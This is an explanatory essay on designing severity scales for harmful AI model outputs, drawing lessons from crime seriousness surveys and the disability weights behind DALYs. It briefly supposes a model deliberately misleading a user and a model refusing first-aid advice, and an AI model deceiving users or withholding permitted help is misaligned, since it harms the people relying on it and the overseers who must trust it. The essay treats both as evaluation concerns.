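# Rating the severity of AI harms: lessons from crime seriousness and disease burden scales

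## How crime and disease came to have severity scores

A severity score is a number that represents how bad a harm is compared with others. Criminologists have worked on such scores for crimes since the 1960s. Health researchers have scored states of health since the early 1970s, and in the early 1990s they extended the work to diseases and injuries worldwide. In both fields, researchers write short descriptions of crimes or states of health, ask people (the raters) to judge them, and turn the answers into a scale. The companies that develop AI models, and the outside groups that test them, now face a similar task. They collect harmful model outputs (single responses or actions) and have to decide which matter most.

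Researchers in both fields began scoring severity because they were dissatisfied with plain counts. The FBI's crime index added up seven types of offence known to the police, from homicide to car theft, counting each offence as one. *The National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985), published by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics, pointed out that a hundred extra pickpocketings therefore raised the crime rate as much as a hundred extra murders. Health statistics had a similar defect. A table of deaths counts the death of a five-year-old child the same as that of a ninety-year-old man, and it leaves out blindness, depression and other conditions that people live with for decades.

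### Crime: from an index of delinquency to a national survey

Thefts vastly outnumber violent crimes, so when all crimes are simply added together, a slight fall in theft can hide a real rise in violence. Legal categories do not help much, because each covers a wide range of events. Most people regard robbery as worse than burglary because the robber confronts the victim, but a schoolyard robbery may net only lunch money and a museum burglary several masterpieces. One solution is to publish a separate rate for each offence and not add them up. Rossi and Henry, quoted in the Bureau of Justice Statistics report, thought separate rates were defensible but an overall rate that counts every crime equally was not. The report accepted separate rates but still called for a single figure for public use, modelled on a cost-of-living index.

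In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang tried to score the seriousness of crimes. They wrote one-sentence descriptions of criminal acts from the Philadelphia police code and had university students, juvenile court judges and police officers judge how serious each was. They used these judgements as weights in an index of delinquency, which they intended as a better way to report police and court statistics. They also wanted the index to handle events that involve several crimes. If a man robs and rapes a shop clerk, the police can record one crime or two. If they record only the more serious crime, someone has to decide which that is, and the record omits the rest of the harm. With a weight for each component, the whole event can be scored.

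Many studies followed. *Measuring crime seriousness perceptions* (Stylianou, 2003) reviewed four decades of this research, most of it based on surveys. In the largest survey, conducted in 1977 by Wolfgang and his colleagues, 60,000 adults in the United States together rated 204 offences. The scores run from 0.2 for a child who skips school to 72.1 for a bomb that kills 20 people in a public building.

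The researchers hoped that lawmakers would use the scores to check whether sentences were proportionate and to allocate scarce police and court resources, and that statisticians would use them to tell whether crime was really rising. But in 1985 the bureau's director wrote in the foreword that a crime rate weighted by seriousness still needed more development. The scores also give some reason for caution. Intentionally injuring a person who then dies scores 35.6 and picking a pocket of $10 scores 3.3, so taken literally, eleven pickpocketings outweigh a killing. Weighting crimes this way is better than counting them all equally, but hardly anyone would allocate police by that ratio.

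### Disease: the disability-adjusted life year

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year of life by how good the person's health is, dates from the early 1970s, according to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Its first users wanted to measure the quality of health care. Scores for diseases worldwide came two decades later. In 1992 the World Bank commissioned a study of the world's diseases for its 1993 *World Development Report*, which was to recommend packages of cost-effective health care for countries at different income levels. Christopher Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at the World Health Organization (WHO) carried out this first Global Burden of Disease study with more than 100 other scientists, according to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*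 (Mathers, 2020). They covered over 100 diseases and injuries, and they needed a single unit that could measure both a death from measles and ten years of back pain.

Their unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), equals one year of healthy life lost. Its formula has two parts, one for early death and one for time in poor health.

DALYs = years of life lost (YLL) + years lived with disability (YLD)

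To calculate the first part, analysts multiply the number of deaths at each age by the years a person of that age could still expect to live. For the second part, as Turner and colleagues describe it, analysts multiply the number of people living with a condition by its disability weight, a severity score from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead). If the condition lasts less than a year, they also multiply by the fraction of the year it lasts.

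*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) reports a weight of roughly 0.05 for the lasting effects of an untreated forearm fracture. At that weight, twenty years in the state count as much as one year of life lost (20 × 0.05 = 1), and 1,000 people who live with it for a year lose 50 DALYs, the same as a single death with 50 years of life remaining. Small weights can therefore add up to a large burden, and many states have them: 58 of the 220 that Salomon and colleagues scored lie below 0.05, as do 57 of the 210 in the more recent Dutch study *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*. An error of 0.02 hardly matters for severe multiple sclerosis, which has a weight of 0.71, but for a common mild condition it can double the estimated burden or remove most of it.

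The weights have gone through three main versions. For the 1993 report, a panel of experts assigned one weight to each of six classes of disability, defined by how much a condition limits daily activities. For the 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals weighted 483 consequences of disease and injury, partly by a method that compares numbers of patients. Critics objected to the method and to the choice of judges. For the 2010 round of the study, Salomon and colleagues asked about 30,000 members of the public, in household surveys in five countries and on the web, which of two people described to them was healthier.

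Other parts of the unit also changed. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, acknowledged that the DALY rested on "social choices", including a lower value for years lived in childhood and old age and a discount of three percent a year on future health. Homedes (1996), in *The Disability-Adjusted Life Year (DALY)*, calculates that a girl who dies of polio at five, with almost 78 years ahead of her, loses about 36 DALYs. Without the two adjustments, the total would be almost 78. The burden study has applied neither adjustment since its 2010 round, so DALY totals from before and after are not directly comparable, even for the same disease and number of patients.

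The first results surprised many health officials who knew the world's diseases from death statistics. Mathers notes that mental disorders and road accidents were among the leading causes of burden in 1990, alongside childhood diseases. Homedes lists three purposes for DALYs: setting priorities among health services, finding disadvantaged groups for programmes to reach, and giving evaluators a common measure of what a programme achieves. In practice, setting priorities meant dividing the cost of each treatment by the DALYs it averts and funding those with the lowest cost per DALY first. The 2003 WHO guide to cost-effectiveness analysis recommended DALYs averted as the measure of benefit, though Turner and colleagues observe that WHO's later guidance recommends this less strongly. Disability weights thus influenced decisions about who gets treatment, which partly explains why people have fought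 over them so hard.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The ways a severity score can be used depend on how much information its numbers carry. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens coined the usual terms for describing this in the early 1940s. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates his rule that people should rely only on statistics that still hold when one legitimate way of assigning the numbers is replaced with another, such as inches with centimetres. The examples below come from one of his tables, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*.

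On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Mineral hardness is the standard example. A harder mineral scratches a softer one, but the ranks do not show how much harder it is. Medians and percentiles are safe to use on such a scale, but sums and means are not. Suppose raters place three outputs of one AI model at steps 3, 3 and 3 of a five-step scale, and three outputs of another at 2, 2 and 4. The first model has the worse mean, 3 against 2.67. Relabeling step 4 as 10 and step 5 as 20 preserves the order but raises the second model's mean to 4.67, which makes it the worse of the two. The medians are still 3 and 2.

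An interval scale also makes the differences between scores meaningful. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as between 20 and 30, so averages are meaningful, but zero is only a convention, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Because the zero is arbitrary, totals over unequal numbers of cases can't be meaningfully compared. Three harms of 10 points each total 30, more than one harm of 25. Moving the zero up five points, as an interval scale allows, reverses the order, with 15 for the three harms and 20 for the one.

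A ratio scale has a true zero, and its multiples are meaningful. Length is an example, since four metres is twice two metres. Sums, arithmetic means and geometric means (the averages that suit proportions) are all valid on such a scale. Crime seriousness and disease burden scores both need a ratio scale. The 1977 crime scores are meant to show that an offence scored 20 is twice as serious as one scored 10. The DALY formula multiplies weights by years and adds the products, which makes sense only if half the weight means half the loss. Evidence is needed to establish whether raters' answers have this property. Even on a ratio scale, the combined severity of two harms to the same person may not equal the sum of their separate scores.

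Some statisticians have not accepted Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that designers of statistical software use it to steer analysts towards certain methods without taking account of the early criticisms of it. Their objection to treating the types as strict rules is reasonable, but the reversals above follow from arithmetic, and anyone who averages a five-step severity rating risks them.

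### Where AI developers need such a number

People need to judge the severity of AI harms at three points in a model's life. Before release, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and someone has to decide which of their many findings to fix first and whether any should delay the release. Evaluators also run models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks, and need to know how much each failure should count in the result. After release, staff sort incident reports into those that need immediate action and those that can wait.

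Labelling outputs only as harmful or not has the same problem as the FBI's index. A model might fail on 40 of 1,000 test prompts, each time with a crude insult. After retraining, it might fail on 30, but five of those failures might be usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The failure rate would have dropped from 4 to 3 percent, but the model would be far more dangerous. Separate rates for insults and weapons would reveal the change, as separate crime rates would, and evaluators should publish them in any case. But when one rate falls and another rises, evaluators still need a view on how the two harms compare to decide what to do. A yes-or-no label also discards what raters know about the degree of harm in borderline outputs. The PluriHarms dataset collects graded judgements of harm instead.

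These uses require different kinds of scale. An ordinal ranking is enough for working through a list of findings from worst to least bad. Comparing the mean severity of two models' outputs requires an interval scale. A ratio scale is needed for a benchmark that scores harmless outputs as zero and adds up the rest, and for any claim that one failure is ten times as bad as another.

Researchers studying crime and disease have mainly used three methods to get severity ratings. In magnitude estimation, they assign a number to one reference case, the modulus, and ask raters to score other cases in proportion to it, so that a crime twice as serious gets twice the number. In the person trade-off, they ask how many people would have to be helped in one way for it to be as valuable as helping a given number in another. In paired comparison, they show raters two cases, ask only which is worse (or,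 in the health surveys, which person is healthier), and derive the scale from many such choices.

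## Deciding what the score should measure

With any of these methods, researchers ask a question containing a word such as "serious", "worse" or "healthier", and raters decide for themselves what it means. Criminologists accepted this ambiguity for a long time. Akdeniz (2020), in *What Makes a Crime Serious?*, notes that Rossi and colleagues admitted in 1974 that they had neither defined seriousness nor asked their participants how they understood it. If some raters judge how much damage a crime does and others judge how wicked it is, their average combines two different measures in unknown proportions.

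### Harm, wrongdoing and intent

Kluin, Ansems and Brands (2025), in *On bad intentions and harmful consequences*, tested this with a story about a textile factory whose chemical waste contaminates soil and groundwater. Each of 261 Dutch adults read one of four versions and rated how serious it was from 1 to 7. The manufacturer either dumps the waste to save money or loses it through an accidental leak, and either a neighbouring farmer's cows fall ill or plants and animals suffer no significant damage. The mean ratings were:

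| | Cows fall ill | No significant damage |
|---|---|---|
| Waste dumped on purpose | 6.70 | 5.91 |
| Accidental leak | 5.86 | 4.42 |

Dumping that did no significant damage scored about the same as an accident that made the cows ill, so a reader can't tell from the scores alone which event did the damage. An analyst can't correct for this by subtracting a set amount for intent, because intent added 1.49 points when there was no significant damage but 0.84 when the cows fell ill. Part of that difference may come from the scale, since a rating near 7 has little room to rise. The participants were better educated and more left-wing than the Dutch public, but this is unlikely to explain the gaps because Kluin and colleagues assigned them to the four versions at random.

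Criminologists call the two elements harmfulness (how much damage an act does) and wrongfulness (how blameworthy it is). Intent is a large part of wrongfulness but not all of it. Stealing $15 from a close friend may seem more wrong than stealing it from a stranger, though both thefts are deliberate.

In *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, Warr (1989) surveyed 336 Dallas residents and found that a crime's perceived seriousness followed its perceived wrongness or harmfulness, whichever was higher. People mostly saw property crimes as more wrong than harmful and violent crimes as more harmful than wrong, so a single list of seriousness scores may rank thefts by wrongness and assaults by harmfulness. A substantial minority of participants saw no moral difference between the crimes and judged them only by harm.

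Studies elsewhere disagree about whether wrongfulness or harmfulness matters more. *Taking wrongs seriously* (O'Connell and Whelan, 1996) found some evidence in Dublin that seriousness combines both. Akdeniz reports that "badness" explained 42 percent of the variation in the Dublin ratings, and impact on the individual only 10 percent. *Public Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime* (2020), based on 1,278 responses from Belgium, concludes that the public thinks more about morality than consequences, and casts doubt on whether such ratings are a valid guide for policy. But when Akdeniz gave Warr's offences to 310 students in Istanbul, harmfulness was the stronger predictor for about half of them, compared with only five respondents in Dallas.

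Taitz Treshenkov, Turjeman and Dagan (2026), in *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness*, asked 242 adults about 37 offences from the Israeli penal code and built a scale that treats intent as a separate element. Harmfulness again had the most influence throughout, while the influence of intent and wrongfulness depended on the type of crime. Some offences seemed serious more because of their category than because of anything about the offence itself. Something similar could easily happen with AI ratings, where a harmless answer about chemistry might get a high score because someone has filed it under "weapons".

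These samples are too different to show whether the countries differ, since most of Akdeniz's participants, for instance, were law students. Even within Flanders, Visschers and Paoli (2025), in *A Comparison of Public and Police Perceptions of the Seriousness of Crime*, found that the 2,528 residents and 396 police officers they surveyed used both harmfulness and wrongfulness but gave them different weights. Since no fixed formula separates harmfulness from wrongfulness afterwards, anyone who wants to measure damage has to ask about it from the start.

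The choice between measuring harm and measuring wrong probably matters most for minor cases. Akdeniz's students gave the gravest crimes similar ratings for both, but the two ratings differed more for less serious crimes. Some of this is again due to the top of the scale, where neither rating can go higher. Still, a developer who sorts thousands of mildly bad outputs should expect the definition to affect their order more than it affects the order of the few worst ones.

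### Health or wellbeing

A person who goes deaf loses some health, and may also lose a job and much of their social life. A disability weight can measure the loss of health alone or the total loss of wellbeing. The original burden study did not clearly separate the two. Salomon and colleagues chose health for the 2010 round, so they asked who was healthier rather than who was better off.

Salomon and colleagues had two main reasons for measuring health alone. First, governments already give health a special status. Most have ratified treaties that include a right to health, and 135 national constitutions contain provisions on it. Second, the weights had to apply worldwide, and wellbeing depends more than health does on where a person lives. The same injury reduces someone's wellbeing less in a country with disability insurance than in one without it. They called it a reasonable hypothesis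 that people in different countries would agree more about health than about wellbeing, and acknowledged that some critics think the two cannot be separated. The drawback of their choice is that a weight for health alone leaves out effects such as a lost job.

Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that "health" has no clear meaning when treated as a single dimension. People ordinarily describe someone with diarrhoea as ill but not someone who is deaf, so raters may well call the deaf person healthier without considering which condition is worse to live with. Nord expected this to bias comparisons between illnesses and physical disabilities, and also comparisons with death, because people don't describe the dead as ill.

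Some of the published weights look like what Nord feared. Complete hearing loss has a weight of 0.033 and a treated spinal cord injury below the neck has 0.047, but moderate diarrhoea has 0.202. By these figures, a year of complete deafness is only as bad as 60 days of moderate diarrhoea. Under the previous weights, moderate to profound hearing loss scored between 0.12 and 0.33.

This does not prove bias, because the raters, the method and many of the descriptions changed at the same time. Not all disabilities have low weights, either. Blindness has 0.195, and an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck has 0.673, one of the highest in the study. But Nord's objection is hard to dismiss. Salomon and colleagues' descriptions emphasised both symptoms and lost abilities, so they evidently wanted lost abilities to count as lost health. A weight of 0.033 could mean that raters thought deafness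 was a small loss, or that they did not think of it as a matter of health at all, and their answers do not show which. Nord also disputed the scaling and the claimed international agreement, but this ambiguity would remain even if both were sound.

### What could make a model output severe

"Harmful" is at least as vague as "serious" or "healthy". A rater asked how harmful a model output is might consider how offensive the text is, how much it adds to someone's ability to do harm (often called uplift), how bad the outcome would be, how likely that outcome is, or whether the user or the model meant harm.

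Suppose a model gives a user workable instructions for poisoning a town's reservoir. A successful attack would kill 1,000 people, but hardly any users would try it, and the instructions raise the chance of a successful attack by only one in a million. Another model wrongly assures a user that two medicines are safe to take together, a mistake with a 1 in 200 chance of killing one person. The reservoir instructions are 1,000 times as bad if the score measures the worst outcome, but they add only 0.001 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by the added chance). The medical mistake adds 0.005, which makes it five times as bad on that measure. A rater who judges offensiveness might score both at zero, since neither response has to contain an offensive word.

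The ranking by expected deaths depends on a guess about how much the instructions raise the chance of an attack. If they raised it by one in 100,000 instead, they would score twice as bad as the medical mistake. Few people could know such a figure to within a factor of ten. The number of deaths in a successful attack is uncertain too, but a description can state it. This is a good reason to score severity assuming the outcome happens, and to estimate probability separately. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act also named severity and probability as factors in classifying AI systems as high-risk.

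Another reason to keep probability out of the ratings is that raters may misjudge it. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death. Few people are troubled if the risk comes from driving out to buy headache tablets, but most are alarmed if it comes from poisonous gas threatening their city, although the expected number of deaths is five in both cases. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat the familiar risk as zero and exaggerate the frightening one. Attacks that use AI are much more like the gas than the drive, so ratings that include probability will probably overstate their severity.

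Raters may also imagine an outcome if they aren't given one. In the 1977 American survey, as Kluin and colleagues note, a factory that knowingly polluted a city's water supply scored higher when the description mentioned no victims than when it mentioned one death. Perhaps, without a number, raters assumed that many people had died.

Intent also needs its own record. If two users follow the same bad advice with the same result, the damage is the same whatever anyone intended. But a user's intent affects how likely the harm is and whether the developer should close the account. And if a model misled the user deliberately rather than by mistake, the developer has less reason to trust it on other tasks.

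Which record matters most depends on the decision. *One rule for the goose, one for the gander?* (Lens, 2017) reports an experiment on court cases in which people's reactions to offenders followed the severity of the crime, while their reactions to victims also depended on the harm the victim had experienced. Similarly, staff helping someone injured by a model's bad advice mainly need to know how badly off that person is. Staff deciding whether to retrain the model also need to know whether it was being deceptive.

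### Worse than what?

Even "damage" is an incomplete definition, because harming people means making them worse off, and a rater needs to know what to compare their situation with. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of wellbeing that counts as normal or acceptable in the situation. In the simplest version of their definition, harm is how far the actual outcome falls below that level.

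The choice of default can reverse a ranking even when the medical facts stay the same. In one of their examples, a patient can take medication, which keeps them stable at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which either cures them completely (1) or kills them (0). Suppose the chance of death is 10 percent. If the default is full health, medication does 0.5 of harm and surgery an expected 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. But a patient who has been on the medication for years may regard 0.5 as normal. Medication then does no harm, and surgery does an expected 0.05.

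The full definition also takes account of what was possible:

harm = the lower of (default, best available alternative) − actual outcome, or zero if this is negative

Their example is a restaurant bill of $100, where the customary tip is $20. A diner who has only $5 and leaves $1 harms the waiter by $4, because the waiter could have got at most $5. If the diner has $30, the same tip harms the waiter by $19. On this view, a model that gives poor medical advice does harm only to the extent that it could have given better advice.

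Measuring harm against doing nothing implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though the baseline seems natural. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection to the rival definition proposed by Richens, Beard and Thompson, which compares each treatment with no treatment. The two definitions give different results for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the rest, so 80 percent survive either way. Under the rival definition, Treatment 1 harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms the 10 percent who would have recovered without it. Beckers and colleagues also compare the treatments with each other and use a broader account of what counts as causing a death, so they find that Treatment 1 harms 16 percent and Treatment 2 harms 20 percent.

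A benchmark that compares each output with no answer at all would give a perfect score to a model that refuses to explain how to stop severe bleeding. Comparing each output with a competent, harmless answer avoids this.

Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline, usually what the person could have done without the output. If the reservoir instructions are already in any library, the output adds little. But evaluators should be careful about counting other AI models in that baseline. If five models give out the same instructions, none of them adds anything beyond the other four, and every developer can report zero uplift.

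### Testing a one-sentence definition

Before collecting any ratings, a builder can test a definition by writing pairs of outputs that differ in only one respect. Two colleagues then separately use only the definition to decide which output in each pair is worse, or whether they are equally bad. Any disagreement points to something the definition leaves open.

A draft definition might read, "Severity is how much worse off people would be if the described outcome happened than if the model had given a competent, harmless answer." Under this definition, an outcome with 20 deaths is worse than one with a single death, and refusing to give first aid advice is worse than giving it correctly. The definition does not mention intent, so instructions for a poisoning are equally severe whether the user says they are for a murder or a novel. But it is unclear whether instructions that anyone can find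 in a library are as severe as instructions that nobody has published. One rater may call them equal, because the same number of people would die. Another may say that the library instructions do no harm, because the attacker would have succeeded anyway. Adding "assuming the user could not have got the same help elsewhere" makes the two equally severe and leaves availability to the estimate of probability.

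The builder should then give raters some pairs of descriptions that the definition treats as equal. If the definition is based on damage, the deliberate and accidental spills that did no significant damage should get about the same score. The Dutch raters, who had no definition, scored them 1.49 points apart. If a gap like that remains after raters have read the definition, they are still scoring wrongfulness, and the builder has to change the question or leave intent out of the descriptions.

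## Writing the descriptions that people judge

Once a scale's builder has defined severity, someone has to write the short descriptions that raters will judge. Most raters have never seen the crime or lived with the illness described, so their scores depend heavily on which details the writer includes.

### Consequences instead of legal labels

Sellin and Wolfgang thought a legal label such as "assault" was a poor basis for a score. According to *Measuring the Severity of Self-Reported Delinquency* (Kern and Bales, 1980), their reason was that a label contains no information about how much harm the offence did. Their system requires information about the extent of injury, theft and damage in each event.

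The word "robbery" leaves out whether the robber had a weapon, whether the victim ended up in hospital and how much money the robber got. Raters have to imagine these details, and two raters who give different scores may have pictured different robberies.

Kern and Bales's results indicate how much such details matter. They asked 81 criminology students to score 20 offences by category rating, then ranked each student's answers from 1 (least serious) to 20. Armed robbery had a mean rank of 16.8 and unarmed robbery 13.3. Theft ranged from 5.2 for goods worth less than $10 to 14.4 for goods worth more than $1,000, so on average the students ranked the most expensive theft above unarmed robbery.

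Even so, Kern and Bales kept their descriptions short and close to the legal labels. They wanted to score questionnaires in which teenagers report their own offences, most of which list offences by name. They expected more specific questions to produce fewer admissions, and probing for details to make the teenagers suspicious. A score for "robbery at gunpoint in which the victim needs hospital treatment" is no use if teenagers are asked only about robbery. AI incident reports could easily have the same problem. If staff record only "dangerous medical advice", nobody can later tell whether the score for advice that caused liver failure applies. The builder should therefore design the incident form and the descriptions together.

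### Who chooses the details

Describing consequences gives the writer more influence over the scores. Lynch and Danner (1993), in *Offense Seriousness Scaling*, objected that researchers who write crime scenarios decide in advance which dimensions of seriousness the scenarios contain. If no scenario mentions whether the victim knew the offender, researchers cannot learn from the survey whether this matters to people. Lynch and Danner also pointed out that it is hard to build a representative sample of crimes from written scenarios.

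Lynch and Danner proposed a method based on real crimes as a complement to scenarios. Victims rate the seriousness of what happened to them, and researchers use regression to estimate how much each attribute of the event, such as the relationship between victim and offender, contributes to the rating. Economists use the same approach to estimate the value of a garden, which isn't sold separately from its house, from the prices of many houses with and without gardens. Lynch and Danner described their evidence for the method as "more suggestive than conclusive".

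A developer could ask people harmed by a model's outputs to rate what happened to them. They might mention consequences the developer had not thought of, such as months spent correcting a false accusation. But researchers would still choose which attributes to record, people who died could not take part, and most victims could judge only from their own experience. Attacks that have not happened yet also have no victims, so the developer would still need scenarios for many of the worst outcomes. Victims' accounts are probably most useful for deciding what to put in the descriptions.

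### The revision of the disability weights

The best evidence on wording comes from the burden study. After critics questioned several of its 2010 weights, including those for hearing loss and spinal cord injury, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) revised 30 of the descriptions. Some had left out an important consequence, and others were inconsistent with the descriptions of related conditions. The researchers then asked 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden the same question as in 2010, which of two people was healthier, and combined the answers with those from the earlier surveys.

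For the 185 health states whose wording stayed the same, the 2010 and 2013 weights correlated at 0.992, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This overstates the weights' stability, because the 2013 weights include the 2010 answers. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) analysed the European answers alone in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*. The resulting weights shared about 80 percent of their variation with the 2010 weights, whereas a correlation of 0.992 implies 98 percent. Still, no state with unchanged wording moved by more than about 0.13 between the two studies.

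Two of the states with new wording changed much more. Complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215, and a treated spinal cord injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296. A year of complete deafness had been rated equal to 60 days of moderate diarrhoea, and was now rated slightly worse than a full year of it. The old description of deafness left out difficulties in communicating and relating to other people. The new one, in *Global and Regional Burden of Disease 2000–2015*, includes them and adds that they "often cause worry, depression or loneliness". The old description of the spinal injury left out incontinence, and the new one includes "difficulties with urine and bowel control".

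The other levels of hearing loss help to show what the added sentence did:

| Hearing loss | 2010 weight | 2013 weight | Emotional effects in the new description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.005 | 0.010 | None |
| Moderate | 0.023 | 0.027 | None |
| Severe | 0.032 | 0.158 | Worry or depression at times |
| Profound | 0.031 | 0.204 | Worry, depression or loneliness often |
| Complete | 0.033 | 0.215 | Worry, depression or loneliness often |

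The large increases begin exactly where the descriptions start to mention emotional effects. In 2010, raters barely distinguished between severe, profound and complete hearing loss. Raters seem to have been influenced more by a sentence about loneliness than by how much the person could hear. Only the European raters saw the new wording, so the change of raters may explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since adding the same raters' answers changed the other weights much less.

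The higher weight for deafness is not necessarily correct. Deafness isolates many people, and the old description omitted this. But some deaf people are neither lonely nor depressed, and the new description makes these feelings part of the condition. Depression also has its own weight, 0.145 for a mild episode, so analysts who record a deaf person's depression as a separate condition may count some of the loss twice. Loneliness arguably belongs to wellbeing, which the burden study was meant to leave out. Whether to include the sentence depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and raters can't settle that by comparing descriptions.

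Inconsistent descriptions caused a different kind of error. In 2010, losing one arm had a weight of 0.130, but losing both arms, with treatment, had a weight of only 0.044. Hardly anyone would call losing one arm worse than losing both if the descriptions were otherwise alike, but the entry for one arm covered people with and without treatment. Salomon and colleagues split that entry in two and made the amputation descriptions more consistent. The weights with treatment were then 0.039 for losing one arm and 0.123 for losing both.

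These problems arose even though the 2010 researchers, Salomon and colleagues, had given their medical experts a worksheet of symptoms and abilities to help them decide what each description should cover. Someone building a scale could go further and require an entry for every item on the worksheet, including "none" where it applies. Reviewers could then tell whether the writer had considered loneliness and found it irrelevant or had never thought of it.

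Labels remained a problem after the revision. The researchers generally kept the names of diseases out of the descriptions, because a name that carries a stigma may bias raters. But the descriptions of drug dependence name the drug. A person with mild heroin dependence (weight 0.335) uses heroin or methadone daily, has difficulty controlling the habit and "functions normally" at other times. A person with very mild alcohol use disorder (0.123) drinks daily, has difficulty controlling the urge and also functions normally when sober. The weight for mild heroin dependence is almost the same as the weight for tuberculosis (0.333), whose description includes fever, weakness, shortness of breath and severe weight loss.

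Salomon and colleagues suspect that these weights are high partly because the description names the drug. Raters may also have assumed that heroin does damage the description does not mention. That would be reasonable, but it would make the score depend on their knowledge of drugs. Starting the description of a model output with the word "bioweapon" could have the same effect, even if the output would do little to help anyone make one.

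Taking names out has a drawback too. Haagsma and colleagues found it counterintuitive that profound intellectual disability had a lower weight than back pain, and suggested that the missing disease name might be one reason. Another may be that the description of the disability mentions constant supervision but no distress, while the description of severe back pain includes "sleeps poorly and feels worried". If raters respond strongly to stated suffering, a writer who mentions it for some harms and forgets it for others will distort the ranking.

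Salomon and colleagues concluded that changes in wording mattered more than differences between countries. They recommended basing future descriptions on data from representative samples of people who live with each condition, though they expected this to be a vast undertaking. AI developers could start on a smaller scale by checking their descriptions against incident reports.

### How long the harm lasts

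The DALY formula multiplies weights by time, so the weights should not depend on duration. If raters score a broken leg as mild because it heals in a few weeks, and analysts then multiply that score by a few weeks, the short duration reduces the total twice.

To avoid this, Salomon and colleagues limited the 2010 household surveys to health states that could realistically last a lifetime and that they could describe in 35 words or fewer. Fewer than half of the 220 states met both criteria. They kept short-lived conditions for the web survey, where they could ask raters to imagine a temporary illness.

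This approach works only if raters compare temporary conditions in the same way as permanent ones. For the 2013 study, researchers randomly assigned people to compare two conditions that both lasted either one week or the rest of a person's life. The results for the 108 conditions that appeared in both versions of the survey correlated at 0.981. There were a few exceptions. For example, untreated AIDS came out worse as a lifelong condition than its one-week result predicted, and speech problems came out milder.

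The test supports using both kinds of answer to rank conditions and estimate the distances between them. But the two people in each pair had their conditions for the same length of time, so the test does not show how raters would compare a week of severe pain with a lifetime of mild pain. It also could not detect whether a longer duration makes every condition seem worse relative to death.

Harms from model outputs range from a wasted hour to permanent injury. If evaluators plan to multiply scores by duration, they should give every description the same duration where realistic. If they don't plan to multiply, they should state in each description how long the harm lasts. The same applies to the number of people affected. The description "200 people lose their savings" already includes the number, so evaluators who multiply its score by 200 count it twice.

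### Harm ratings and small changes of wording

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined how details affect ratings of AI harms. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training models on people's judgements of their outputs. The researchers used the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a model were, from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of very similar requests that the same people had rated, and decided from the content that one request should be more harmful in four of the pairs. The mean ratings for those four were:

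| Subject of the request | What makes one version more harmful | Less harmful version | More harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining children's trust online | The children are under 12, not 14 to 16 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| A story about children tormenting a cat | More graphic detail | 68.2 | 74.2 |
| Household objects used for self-injury | No stated wish to avoid the risks | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| School records | Personal details, not only grades | 28.4 | 51.1 |

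The averages all moved in the expected direction, but many individual ratings did not. The supposedly milder request scored more than 15 points lower in only 27 percent of 392 comparisons, and more than 15 points higher in 8 percent. In the other 65 percent, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. One rater gave 100 to the milder story about the cat and 6 to the graphic one.

Not all of the 65 percent should count as mistakes. Someone who rates both requests about children at 95 may think that both are close to the worst thing a person could ask. For the self-injury question, the right answer depends on what the score is meant to measure. If raters are meant to assume that the outcome occurs, a stated wish to avoid the risks should not change the rating. The reversals are harder to defend, and Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that these raters were not engaging with the content.

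The researchers considered the requests in the other three pairs equivalent. The ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases, but differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems had mean ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, a larger gap than in three of the four pairs that were supposed to differ. The reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, though, because the higher-rated one mentions "ignoring alarms", while the other asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like something an operator might want.

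Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that many ratings are judgements people form on the spot from whatever stands out in the text, and that some reflect no real opinion. They want developers to check whether ratings measure anything stable before deciding how to combine them. They acknowledge that this is their interpretation of the patterns, since they could not observe what the raters were thinking. Seven pairs are also too few to estimate how common the problem is, and the raters judged requests, not model outputs. But the reactor example is a good reason to test descriptions, because a difference in phrasing that a writer hardly notices may change a score more than a difference the writer cares about.

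### Describing a model output

The builder of a severity scale has to decide whether raters should see the full output or a summary. Some outputs contain pages of code or chemistry, and few members of the public could tell whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work. It makes sense for a specialist to read the full output, work out what could happen if someone acted on it, and describe that outcome for the raters. If several outcomes are possible, each needs its own description, so that evaluators can combine its severity score with a separate estimate of its probability.

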